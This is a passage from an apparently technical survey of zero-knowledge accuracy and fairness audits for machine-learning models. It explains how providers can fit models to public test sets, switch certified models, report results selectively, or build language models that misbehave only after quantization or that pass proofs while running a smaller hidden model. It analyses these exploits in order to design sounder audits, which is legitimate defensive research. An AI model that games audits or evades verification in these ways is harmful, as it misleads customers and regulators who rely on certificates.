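$$\mathrm{acc}_D(T)\ \le\ \Pr[y=\text{deny}]+\Pr[x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of a test claim}]$$

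In the insurer example, the first term is 60%. The owner chooses $\varepsilon$, and the second term becomes small if exact repeats are rare. For a suitable $\varepsilon$, the owner wins the game with certainty, unless denying nearly everything is accurate.

Luck and colleagues tested how well this works on six real tabular datasets common in fairness research, on topics such as employment, income, credit and reoffending. The audit used 1,000 records from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and they set aside 30% of the data to estimate true accuracy. Accuracy measured in the audit stayed high on all six datasets while true accuracy fell. In the most extreme case, a decision tree scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh records.

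An accuracy of 30% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing. The aim of this experiment was to make the model wrong as often as possible outside the test set. Few companies would want that, but the result shows that an owner can set a model's accuracy on the test set and its accuracy elsewhere almost independently.

In another experiment, closer to the insurer's situation, the owner wanted to deny as many cases as possible. The experiment used US employment records in place of insurance claims. In the most extreme setting, the model scored close to 100% in the audit, but its true accuracy was about 60%, because it denied nearly all fresh cases and denial was correct in about 60% of them. On the test set, its denial rate stayed close to that of an honestly trained model, so an auditor who also checked that rate would not have noticed anything wrong.

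The proof doesn't cover models that combine many trees, but the approach also worked in experiments with XGBoost on three data sets. It worked less well with neural networks. On the employment records, a network averaged 88.82% on the test set and 69.83% on held-out data over ten runs, so it would have passed an 85% threshold but failed a 95% one. By the formula for partial knowledge, it behaved as if it had stored the answers to about 63% of the test set. Luck and colleagues chose a shallow network with very large layers to encourage memorisation, and they call the evidence for neural networks preliminary. They did not test language models.

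They found a similar gap for fairness. On three data sets, they trained trees that treated men and women almost identically in the audit. On fresh data, the trees approved almost everyone of one sex and almost no one of the other, a difference in approval rates of close to 100 percentage points.

### Why a proof of training doesn't help

A proof of honest training does not solve the problem, because the owner still chooses the training data and can do so after seeing the test claims. The proof only ensures that the training algorithm produced the model from some committed data set. The tree in the theorem about decision trees already meets this condition, since the owner runs a standard algorithm without any deviation. The owner could therefore prove honest training, prove 100% accuracy on the test set, and still deny every other claim. Luck and colleagues describe this wrongdoing as "upstream"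 of anything the audit certifies.

They also found that simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the test data did not reveal the problem.

A proof of training also takes a lot of computation. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues tested theirs on logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, using 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second. Producing the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. The verifier needed less than half a minute.

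Restricting owners to simple models gives some protection, because a tree with ten leaves can't single out 400 claims. But by a standard result in learning theory, even a model that looks simple, such as a linear classifier with 1,024 features, can reproduce any set of answers to 1,000 test claims if no claim's features are a linear combination of the others'. This classifier would still have much less freedom than a large tree in how it treats all other claims. Luck and colleagues leave open how a neural network's capacity relates to the size of the possible gap.

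Further proofs could limit what the owner puts into the training data. Garg and colleagues mention a proof that the committed data set contains particular examples, and *ZKBoost* suggests proving that the data come from approved sources or leave out certain content. A proof that no test claim occurs in the training data would rule out only exact copies. Records from independent sources would restrict the owner more. For a related problem with privacy certificates, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would withstand other kinds of manipulation.

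A proof of training is still useful for purposes other than accuracy audits. Garg and colleagues consider a company accused of stealing a model, or of skipping a required safety measure during training. Those disputes are about how the company made the model, not how well it works.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit schemes to see how common the gap is. Besides those already discussed, these include three that certify other properties. Confidential-DPproof proves that an owner used a training method designed to protect the people in the training data. OATH checks whether a model treats groups equally, both before deployment and on customers' later queries. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about the fairness of their own result.

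The nine also include the accuracy protocol in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022). In this protocol, the owner must commit to its model before the client reveals the test set.

| Scheme | Certified property | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | If the test set is public | The timing of the commitment is left open |
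| zkCNN | Accuracy | If the test set is public | The timing of the commitment is left open |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | If the test set is public | The timing of the commitment is left open |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Group fairness | Yes | The owner chooses the data |
| P2NIA | Group fairness | Yes | The owner supplies the data |
| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy of training data | Yes | The owner chooses the training data, and there is no test set |
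| OATH | Group fairness | No | It also checks customers' queries |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | No | It certifies each result separately |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy | No | The owner commits before seeing the test set |

Six of the nine are therefore at least partly exposed, including three of the four that certify accuracy. For those three, the exposure depends on which test data the auditor uses. Their descriptions mention public data sets, which an owner would know in advance, but the proofs would avoid this problem if the owner first saw the test data after committing to a model.

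The resilient schemes have limits too. In OATH, either side may supply the data for the first check. If the owner supplies it, that check is vulnerable, and only the later checks on customers' queries provide protection. FairProof guarantees nothing before deployment. Kang and colleagues get the order right, but Luck and colleagues point out that the Kang protocol has no formal guarantee about data outside the test set.

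The survey is not meant to be exhaustive. It leaves out pvCNN, a scheme by Weng and colleagues in which developers never see the test inputs and so cannot store the answers in the model, as long as the testers are independent and the encryption holds. It also leaves out the attestations of South and colleagues, which cover results on public inputs. In their workflow, the developer prepares the model before selecting the test data. This order gives no protection if the data come from a public benchmark, because the developer could have studied the benchmark long before selecting it.

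Luck and colleagues object that the earlier schemes' guarantees may not be the ones a real audit needs. They stress that none of the schemes is technically broken, and they did not forge a proof or open a commitment to a second model.

### What the earlier papers promised

Cryptographers who design these schemes could reply that they never promised more than an accuracy figure on a named data set. Zhang and colleagues define soundness for that figure, and their proof establishes it. Cryptographers can't be blamed if someone reads "95% on this list" as "95% in general".

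This reply is correct as a defence of the theorems, and for some purposes a claim about a fixed test set is enough. If researchers publish a benchmark score for a model with secret weights, a proof can show that they didn't invent the number. South and colleagues consider their attestation sufficient for confirming scientific results in this sense. A claim about the test set is also enough when that set is the whole population of interest, such as a closed archive that a model has to sort once.

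But the papers also explain why someone would want an accuracy proof, and most of those reasons concern new data. Liu and colleagues motivate zkCNN by describing users who want to know that their predictions come from a highly accurate network. In the protocol of Kang and colleagues, the client is deciding whether to buy a model or pay for its future predictions. These people care about the score on old examples only as evidence of how the model will do on their own data.

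South and colleagues distinguish between confirming a published score and relying on a model in use. They warn that systems that do well on some benchmarks may do worse elsewhere, and they call the choice of data set critical. For deployment, they propose checking that the model answering a customer has the same hash as the model that passed the test. This stops a provider from switching to a worse model after the audit, but a model with stored test answers still passes the check because it is the same model that was tested.

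Under this reply, the responsibility therefore falls on whoever turns the proof into a certificate. An auditor who used a public test set can truthfully certify that the committed model labels 95% of the claims in that set correctly. If the certificate also states when the owner committed to the model and when the test claims first became available to the owner, a customer can tell whether the 95% is evidence of the model's accuracy on other claims.

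## Soundness for accuracy on new data

If an insurer commits to its model before anyone draws the test claims, it can't fit the model to them, so the model's score is evidence of how it will do on other claims. Luck and colleagues base an audit protocol on this order of events, called commit-sample-prove, and prove that the protocol gives distributional soundness, which is a guarantee about the model's true accuracy, up to a stated margin and error probability.

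### The protocol

1. The insurer commits to its model $h$ and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws $n$ labelled claims at random from the population $D$ and sends them to the insurer as the test set $S$.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model makes few enough errors on $S$.

The cryptography is the same as before. Luck and colleagues note that the accuracy proofs of Zhang and colleagues, zkCNN and ezDPS could all serve in the third step. The insurer may know the population well and may have trained on millions of claims from it, as long as it cannot predict which claims the auditor will draw. Storing the answers to old claims in the model gains the insurer nothing if new claims rarely repeat old ones.

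Luck and colleagues work with error rates instead of accuracies:

$$\mathrm{err}_S(h) = 1-\mathrm{acc}_S(h), \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h) = 1-\mathrm{acc}_D(h)$$

A sample of modest size cannot reliably distinguish a model with a true error of 5.0% from one with 5.1%. The protocol therefore uses a target error $t$ and a margin $\delta$. The auditor accepts if the measured error is at most $t+\delta$. A model whose true error is at most $t$ will almost always pass, and a model whose true error exceeds $t+2\delta$ will almost always fail. Between these limits, either result is possible.

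Suppose the auditor wants a certificate to mean a true accuracy of at least 95%, with a margin of two percentage points. Then $t+2\delta$ is 5%, so the pass mark is a measured accuracy of 97%, and only a model with a true accuracy of at least 99% can count on passing. With the same margin and a pass mark of 95%, a certificate would guarantee a true accuracy of only 93%.

### Relaxed knowledge soundness

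Ordinary knowledge soundness requires an extractor that can obtain a model with the claimed score on $S$ from the insurer's program. Luck and colleagues require a model with a low true error. In their definition, every efficient prover has an efficient extractor with

$$p_{\mathrm{ext}} \ge p_{\mathrm{acc}} - \kappa^*$$

where $p_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is again the probability that the auditor accepts. The extractor now succeeds if it finds a model $h$ that opens the insurer's commitment and has $\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le t+2\delta$, or if it finds two different models that open the same commitment. Luck and colleagues call the property "relaxed" because the limit is $t+2\delta$ and not $t$. The extractor doesn't have to calculate the true error, which nobody can do.

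Let $\kappa$ be the knowledge error of the accuracy proof, and let $p_{\mathrm{bad}}$ be the largest probability with which any fixed model with a true error above $t+2\delta$ passes on a random test set. The main theorem is that commit-sample-prove satisfies the definition with

$$\kappa^* = \kappa + p_{\mathrm{bad}}$$

Therefore, if the insurer knows no good model that fits its commitment, the auditor accepts with probability at most $\kappa+p_{\mathrm{bad}}$, plus the negligible chance that the insurer breaks the binding property. Unlike the prediction and accuracy games, this definition lets the insurer produce the commitment in any way. It also covers malformed commitments, provided the accuracy proof checks that the commitment contains a valid model.

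The theorem also protects the insurer's interests, because a model that meets the target $t$ fails only with a small probability $p_{\mathrm{fail}}$, due to unlucky samples. The proof of zero knowledge requires $p_{\mathrm{fail}}$ to be negligible, because the simulator imitates only successful audits. With test sets of a practical size, $p_{\mathrm{fail}}$ may be closer to one in a thousand. Luck and colleagues suggest accepting a slightly weaker form of zero knowledge in that case. The loss seems minor, since the auditor learns only that the model failed.

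### Why the extractor draws a second test set

The proof would be short if every commitment fixed exactly one model and the extractor could read that model directly from the commitment. The model would then be fixed before the auditor drew $S$, so a bad one would pass with probability at most $p_{\mathrm{bad}}$. Luck and colleagues mention that public-key encryption makes such commitments possible.

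With the commitments that most systems use, however, many models fit each string. The extractor gets a model out of the insurer's program while the program is proving its score, after it has seen $S$, so in principle the program could have picked that model to suit $S$. The probability that a fixed model passes on a random test set doesn't apply to a model chosen this way.

After obtaining a model $h$, the extractor therefore returns the program to just after the commitment. It then repeatedly draws a fresh test set $S'$ and extracts again, until it gets a second model $h'$ that passes on the test set it was extracted with. If $h'$ differs from $h$, the extractor has opened one commitment in two ways. If they are the same, $h$ has passed on a test set drawn after $h$ was known, which a bad model rarely does.

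Repeating until success might seem to give a bad model extra chances, but the effect cancels out. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that a single extraction succeeds. The extractor gets past its first attempt with probability $\sigma$. After that, the probability that its next success returns the same bad model is at most $p_{\mathrm{bad}}/\sigma$, and

$$\sigma\cdot\frac{p_{\mathrm{bad}}}{\sigma}=p_{\mathrm{bad}}$$

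We can calculate the running time in the same way. The extractor makes one attempt, and with probability $\sigma$ it needs about $1/\sigma$ more, so it makes two attempts on average, however small $\sigma$ is.

### How many test claims the auditor needs

To bound $p_{\mathrm{bad}}$, Luck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1. For any model chosen before the sample,

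$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{err}_S(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(h)|\ge\delta\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

A model with a true error above $t+2\delta$ passes only if its measured error is at least $\delta$ too low. A model with a true error of at most $t$ fails only if its measured error is more than $\delta$ too high. The same expression therefore bounds both $p_{\mathrm{bad}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{fail}}$.

With 10,000 claims and a margin of two percentage points, the exponent is $-2\times 10{,}000\times 0.0004=-8$ and the bound is $2e^{-8}$, or 0.00067. Solving for $n$ gives the number of claims for any other failure probability $p$:

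$$n = \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\delta^2}$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of claims needed, while making the failure probability much smaller increases it comparatively little. At a margin of two points, a failure probability of at most $2^{-40}$ (about one in a trillion) requires about 35,500 claims, and $2^{-128}$ requires about 111,800.

Proof systems commonly aim for a security level of $2^{-128}$ because an attacker can make an enormous number of attempts on its own computers. With sampling errors, the insurer gets a new chance only when the auditor draws a new sample, so a bound of $2^{-40}$ should be enough for most audits. But at any practical sample size, $p_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is far larger than $\kappa$, so a stronger proof system would hardly improve the guarantee.

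Hoeffding's inequality is also very cautious here, because it allows for error rates near 50%, where samples vary most. The theorem accepts any valid bound on $p_{\mathrm{bad}}$, and for low error rates Chernoff's bound is much tighter. If the auditor accepts a measured error of at most $a$, a model with a true error of $b>a$ passes with a probability of at most

$$\exp\!\left(-n\left[a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right]\right)$$

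For a certificate of 95% and a pass mark of 97%, $a$ is 0.03 and $b$ is 0.05:

| Bound on the chance that a bad model passes | Claims needed by Hoeffding | Claims needed by Chernoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00067 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| $2^{-40}$ | 35,500 | 5,700 |
| $2^{-128}$ | 111,800 | 18,200 |

The auditor can also use the tighter bound to lower the pass mark. With 10,000 claims, a pass mark of 95.9% keeps the failure probability below 0.00067, so an honest insurer no longer needs a model that is 99% accurate.

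The guarantee covers average accuracy over all claims. If the auditor also wants to certify accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of the population, only about 500 of the 10,000 claims count. A model with a 5% error rate in that group could then have up to an 8.7% chance of reaching 97% accuracy on the group's claims. Luck and colleagues' fairness version of the protocol has the same limitation, because its bound depends on the size of the smaller group in the sample.

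### What the failure bound means

A failure bound of 0.00067 limits how often bad models pass the audit. The share of bad models among those that pass also depends on how many of the submitted models are bad, so the bound doesn't mean that an accepted model is good with a probability of 99.93%.

Suppose bad models pass with a probability of exactly 0.00067 and good ones always pass. If half of all submitted models are bad, about one accepted model in 1,500 is bad. If 99% are bad, about 6.2% of accepted models are bad, and if all are bad, every accepted model is bad. A customer can't learn from an audit which of these situations applies, but might have some idea from other evidence, such as the insurer's record in earlier audits.

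### Repeated and unreported attempts

An insurer that fails can adjust its model, commit to the new version and ask for another audit. If each audit uses fresh claims, the chance that a bad model passes is at most 0.067% per audit and at most 6.7% over 100 audits. This holds even if the insurer learns from each failure, because every new sample is independent of the model it tests.

An auditor who knows the number of attempts can compensate with a moderate number of additional claims. For 100 attempts, adding about 5,800 claims to each audit brings the total failure probability back to 0.00067. If the number of attempts has no fixed limit, the auditor can allow attempt number $j$ a failure probability of $p/(j(j+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $p$ however many attempts the insurer makes, and the hundredth attempt needs about 11,500 more claims than a single audit would.

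But an auditor may not know about earlier attempts. The insurer could have 100 different auditors test the same model, or 100 variants of it, and publish only the certificate it gets. Each auditor would correctly calculate a failure bound of 0.067%, but the bound that matters to the customer covers all 100 audits and is 6.7%. Because a commitment hides the model, nobody outside the insurer could see how similar the variants were.

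The same happens if the insurer registers many commitments in advance and chooses which one to enter after the test claims are public. With $M$ commitments, the bound becomes $M\cdot 2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. At 10,000 claims, about 1,500 commitments are enough to make the bound useless. The auditor therefore has to record which commitment it is testing before it releases any data.

Selective reporting already happens on public leaderboards. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. A register that lists every commitment and every result, including failures and withdrawals, would let customers correct for this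 selection.

Kang and colleagues address the problem by having both sides pay deposits before the client reveals the test set. In the simple version of their protocol, the owner may run its model on the test set and withdraw if the result is bad, in which case the client forfeits a sum equal to the cost of running the model. An owner whose bad model has a 5% chance of passing would need 20 attempts on average to pass.

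To discourage this, Kang and colleagues suggest that clients deal only with owners who fail or withdraw in at most 1% of their audits. A dishonest owner could stay within this limit by passing 99 sham audits with accomplices for every withdrawal. Kang and colleagues therefore set the audit fee so that 99 sham audits cost twice what the owner receives for withdrawing, which makes it unprofitable to withdraw just for the compensation. But the 99 fees add up to only the cost of a few runs of the model on the test set, and a false certificate could easily be worth more. Owners must also deposit a large stake for each model, which makes it expensive to start again under a new name.

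The full version of the protocol deals with withdrawals better. The owner first receives a random part of the test set and may still withdraw cheaply. After it receives the rest, the owner loses its whole deposit if it withdraws, which is more than twice the price of collecting and labelling the test set. The proof covers only the second part. If the examples are independent, a good result on the first part doesn't make a bad model more likely to pass on the second, so the owner gains nothing by withdrawing until it gets an easy first part.

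Kang and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the size of the test set. For a failure probability of 5%, they need 600 examples for a margin of five percentage points, 2,396 for 2.5 points and 14,979 for one point. They estimate that the proofs for a small image classifier would cost between $64 and $1,590. These sample sizes assume that the examples are chosen at random, but the protocol lets the client submit any list. To get a guarantee like that of Luck and colleagues, the protocol would have to require random sampling.

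### Reused and hidden test sets

The insurer sees all the test claims in an ordinary audit, so Luck and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence against any audit that reuses a test set after the owner has learned much of it.

The audit needs far more data if the insurer may choose its model after seeing $S$, because the bound then has to cover every model it could choose. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ models with a description of 10,000 bits, which is enough to describe a small decision tree. Multiplying the Hoeffding bound by that number and solving for $n$ gives about 8.7 million claims at a margin of two points, whereas 10,000 claims are enough if the insurer commits to its model first.

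If an auditor reuses the claims and keeps their labels secret, the scores it reports still reveal information about the labels. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how a contestant can submit random answers, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, about 4,250 random submissions would produce answers that are 95% correct on the test set but no better than guessing on other data. Few auditors would allow so many attempts, though an automated leaderboard might. It would be easier for the insurer to pay experts to label the claims it has seen.

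Statisticians have studied how to reuse data safely when each new question may depend on earlier answers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) that adding random noise to the answers makes the number of questions that can be answered reliably with a test set grow roughly with the square of its size, instead of in proportion to it. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Both methods assume that the person asking has no other access to the test data.

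Reusing a test set doesn't always do much harm. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that had led on the old test sets generally led on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. However, the researchers who developed those models were trying to build good ones, and an auditor can't assume that of an insurer.

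#### Secure computation

Luck and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation as a way to keep the test data hidden during the audit. It lets two parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. The insurer would enter its committed model and the auditor the test claims, and both would learn only whether the model passed.

An auditor could then reuse a test set many times. Suppose a single insurer keeps trying until it passes. Before attempt $j$, it has learned only that the previous $j-1$ attempts failed, so it could have planned the whole series of models in advance. With 100 attempts, the bound is 6.7%, the same as with 100 fresh test sets. If several insurers take turns and some pass, more histories of passes and failures are possible, and each audit can at most double their number. Offsetting each doubling takes about 870 additional claims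 in the shared test set, far fewer than the 10,000 in a fresh one.

However, secure computation takes much more work than an accuracy proof. Kang and colleagues cite a 2021 system that protects against cheating participants and needs up to 550 gigabytes of communication and 657 seconds of computing per example, even for small models. At that rate, 10,000 claims would take 5.5 petabytes and 76 days. Newer systems are probably faster, but collecting new claims may still be less work for an auditor.

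Luck and colleagues mention a third option, which is to keep auditing the model on customers' queries. This continually provides fresh data, but it suits some fairness measures better than accuracy, because nobody knows the correct decision on a new claim until someone reviews it.

#### Oblivious audits

Another method needs less computation and hides only which test cases the auditor looks at. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), the auditor and the provider agree on a large list of candidate cases, and the provider records its model's answer to each. The auditor then reads a random selection of these answers through private information retrieval, which looks up database entries without revealing which ones. A lookup in a one-gibibyte database takes about 0.12 seconds, not counting preparation.

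Godinot and colleagues analyse fairness audits in which the provider falsifies answers. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point. If the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to change answers throughout the list. The auditor also includes control questions to which it already knows the model's real answers, for example from using the service as a customer.

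In their experiments, a provider that wanted to hide half of its unfairness had to change about four times as many answers as in an ordinary audit. The chance of detection roughly doubled in most cases. With 50 control questions, it rose from 68% to 90% for racial bias on a dataset about reoffending, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language bias on a dataset of hate speech. Detection depends on the share of answers that are false, which only doubled because the candidate lists were twice as long as the audit sets. The share rose because the provider, to be safe, hid the whole gap instead of half of it. A longer list alone would have required more false answers without raising the chance of detection.

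The protocol does not prove that the answers come from the model. In an accuracy audit, a provider that knows the list could have experts answer every case on it and score close to 100% on any selection. Even with prediction proofs, a provider that saw the list before committing could store all the answers in its model. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a known list makes manipulation possible. They consider private queries to a committed model a stronger alternative, but too resource-intensive for now.

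### Language models

zkLLMPoT, the proof system for language models by Liang and colleagues, follows the same order as commit-sample-prove. The auditor chooses a measure of quality and a range of acceptable values, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor pick the test texts. Liang and colleagues introduced this order so that developers can't fit the model to the test.

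Their theorem, however, establishes only fixed-set soundness, meaning that a developer can prove a false value on the chosen texts with probability at most about $2^{-127}$. It neither requires the auditor to choose texts at random nor limits how far the result may differ on other texts. If the auditor samples at random and the proof system is knowledge sound, the theorem of Luck and colleagues adds a guarantee for other texts, but the sampling error will be much larger than $2^{-127}$.

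The default measure in zkLLMPoT makes this harder than it is for accuracy. It is the model's average loss, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words that actually follow. A single surprising word can have a very large loss, while Hoeffding's inequality needs values within a fixed range. If the auditor caps the loss of each token at $B$, the bound becomes

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2/B^2}$$

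Here $n$ counts independent texts, not tokens, because the tokens within a text depend on each other. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which training on biomedical papers reduced the loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. Under this bound, an auditor would need 40,000 texts to measure the loss to within 0.1 with a cap of 10 and a failure probability of 0.00067. At zkLLMPoT's benchmark speeds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving 40,000 texts of 512 tokens one after another would take 19 to 27 days on one graphics processor. Losses usually vary much less than the cap allows, so a bound that uses their actual spread would require considerably fewer texts.

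### PAC verification

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied a related problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for learning from random examples. In PAC verification, an untrusted prover helps a verifier decide whether a model is nearly as good as the best one in a given class $\mathcal{H}$, for example all decision trees with ten leaves. For a margin $\alpha$, the verifier should reject, with high probability, any model $h$ with

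$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{err}_D(h')+\alpha$$

Commit-sample-prove instead compares the model's accuracy with a fixed number. If claims are so hard to judge that no tree with ten leaves gets more than 80% right, a tree that gets 79% right can pass PAC verification, though it would fail an audit that requires 95%. If the best such tree gets 99% right, a tree that gets 95% right might fail PAC verification but pass the audit.

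The two problems are also difficult for different reasons. A verifier who can see a model can estimate its error from a moderate number of random examples without a prover's help. Finding out how good the best model in the class is is much harder, because it normally takes as much data as learning that model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a prover can substantially reduce the data the verifier needs for some classes, while for others verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. They don't try to keep the model secret, which is the main difficulty in a zero-knowledge audit. The auditor there compares the model's accuracy only with a number, not with the best model in the class.

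A regulator could ask an insurer to prove both things. PAC verification would address whether the insurer could reasonably have built a better model of the same kind, which an accuracy figure alone does not show.

### Independent claims, correct labels and an honest auditor

The guarantee of commit-sample-prove depends on the auditor allowing for correlation between test claims. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent claims, but real claims often come in clusters. Suppose the 10,000 test claims come from 500 storms, with 20 claims each, and the model is either right or wrong about all the claims from a storm. The auditor then has only 500 independent observations. To keep the failure bound at 0.00067, it would have to widen the margin from two percentage points to nine.

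An auditor with a large archive can avoid this problem by selecting claims from it individually at random. The bound then holds for the archive as a whole, even if the archived claims are related to each other or the auditor never picks the same claim twice. However, a sample from the archive cannot show whether the archive resembles the claims that customers will file.

Wrong labels are common even in well-known test sets. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across ten widely used benchmarks. Their effect depends on how they relate to the model's mistakes. If a share $\eta$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, the expected measured error is

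$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)+\eta\,\big(1-2\,\mathrm{err}_D(h)\big)$$

Random labeling mistakes raise the measured error above the true error for any model that is better than guessing, so they make good models fail more often but don't help bad ones pass. Labels that share the model's mistakes, as the insurer's past decisions might, can help a bad model pass. In the worst case, the guaranteed limit on the true error rises from $t+2\delta$ to $t+2\delta+\eta$, and a larger sample doesn't reduce $\eta$.

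The auditor must also keep the test claims and the method of selecting them secret until the insurer has committed. If the auditor uses a predictable random number generator to pick claims from a public archive, the insurer can work out the test set in advance. A leak after the commitment does not harm the current audit.

Customers can't tell from the proof whether the auditor kept to this order. An auditor who colluded with the insurer could hand over the claims first and then record the steps in the right sequence. To make collusion harder, the auditor could publish a commitment to a large archive of claims and let a public source of randomness select the test claims after the insurer's commitment is timestamped. Anyone could then check the order. A corrupt auditor could still leak the entire archive, but the insurer wouldn't know which claims would be selected, so it would have to store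 the answers to most of them.

Public randomness also protects the insurer, because it keeps the auditor from choosing the test set. Luck and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the protocol but may try to learn about the model from what it sees. An auditor who chose the test set could fill it with copies of a single claim, and the result would reveal the model's decision on that claim. Over many audits, a competitor working with the auditor could learn much about the model, even though every proof was zero-knowledge.

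## From the audited model to the model that answers queries

An accuracy proof applies to the committed model, but customers care about the answers they receive. An insurer could pass the audit with one model and decide real claims with another, which *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls model switching. The insurer can do this without forging a proof, even if the auditor drew the test claims after the commitment.

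### What connects an answer to the certificate

Customers need to know which commitment the auditor certified. If the insurer supplies both the commitment and a valid prediction proof, the customer can check that some committed model denied the claim, but that model might deny every claim and might never have been tested by an auditor. The insurer could also show each customer a different commitment. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, call the requirement that everyone gets answers from the same model "model uniformity". To check it, customers have to get the commitment from the auditor or a public register.

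Customers also need evidence that the certified model produced the answers. If the insurer publishes the right commitment but never proves a prediction, it can answer queries with a different model. A prediction proof with each answer prevents this, because it rules out any answer that differs from the committed model's.

Proving only a sample of the answers takes less computation. The insurer can answer immediately and later produce proofs for the claims that an auditor selects. It has to commit to its answers before it learns which claims were selected. For example, if the auditor always checked claims filed on the first of the month, the insurer could use the certified model on that day only.

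### Model updates

Insurers retrain their models, and each new version needs its own commitment and accuracy proof. If old certificates never expire, the insurer can pick a version for each claim. Take two certified models that are each wrong on 5% of claims, but on different ones. For 10% of claims, at least one model gives a wrong answer, and the insurer can always use that one. Both certificates are true and every prediction proof is valid, yet only 90% of the answers are right. With $k$ valid models $h_1,\ldots,h_k$, the guarantee for the answers falls to

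$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{err}_D(h_i)$$

Ten such models would reduce it to 50%.

A register that gives each commitment a start date and an end date solves this problem, provided that only one model is valid at a time. The date the customer files the claim should determine which version applies. Otherwise, the insurer could delay a claim until a model that favors the insurer takes effect.

Auditing every version in full takes a lot of labelled data. At 10,000 fresh claims per audit, monthly updates would require 120,000 labels a year. For small updates, an auditor could instead use the inequality

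$$\mathrm{acc}_D(h_{\mathrm{new}})\ \ge\ \mathrm{acc}_D(h_{\mathrm{old}})-\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_{\mathrm{new}}(x)\ne h_{\mathrm{old}}(x)]$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the correct decisions are, so unlabelled claims are enough to estimate it. The auditor would draw these claims after the insurer commits to the new version, and the insurer would prove how often the two committed models disagree on them. If they disagree on 0.5% of claims, the update lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Ten such updates could lower it by up to five points, so the insurer would still need a full audit from time to time.

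### Fixed-point versions

Accuracy proofs usually apply to a fixed-point version of the model, in which every number is a multiple of a small, fixed step. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on benchmarks.

Other papers report perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Wang found that the approximations in NanoZK changed it by less than 0.0001, the measurement's detection limit, across six combinations of models and texts. For comparison, Wang cites changes of less than 0.5% for two earlier systems, ZKML and zkLLM, and of roughly 0.05% to 0.5% for zkGPT.

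Perplexity is an average over many words, so it can hide a few changed decisions. Another of Wang's measurements is more informative here. In a 12-layer test model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and approximate outputs, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, stayed below $10^{-8}$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two versions give to "deny". By Pinsker's inequality,

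$$|p-q|\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-8}}\ \approx\ 0.00007$$

If the bound holds for every input, the approximation can change a decision only when the original is within 0.007 percentage points of the threshold. Coarser approximations would affect more claims.

Converting between number formats isn't always necessary. Franzese and colleagues use floating-point numbers throughout their own proofs for logistic regression and a small neural network. For larger networks, they rely on an earlier system, Mystique, which does convert, with a very small loss of accuracy.

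If every answer comes with a prediction proof, customers automatically get the fixed-point version's answers. With spot checks, the insurer has to make sure it serves that version. If it honestly serves the floating-point original instead, and the two versions disagree on 0.1% of claims, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 checks. If the auditor tolerates such mismatches, a dishonest insurer can also give a few false answers without being caught.

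The original and rounded versions can also differ on purpose. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can build a language model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user rounds its weights. An insurer might do the reverse, having a well-behaved rounded version certified while serving an original that behaves differently.

### Accuracy and model size

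*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that a customer who pays for a large language model is getting one. A provider can commit to weights that fit a large declared architecture but let it produce every answer with the computation of a much smaller model. The full architecture would give the same answers, so the proofs are valid.

In the experiment, a genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small model to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The dishonest provider avoided this extra time, and perplexity stayed the same.

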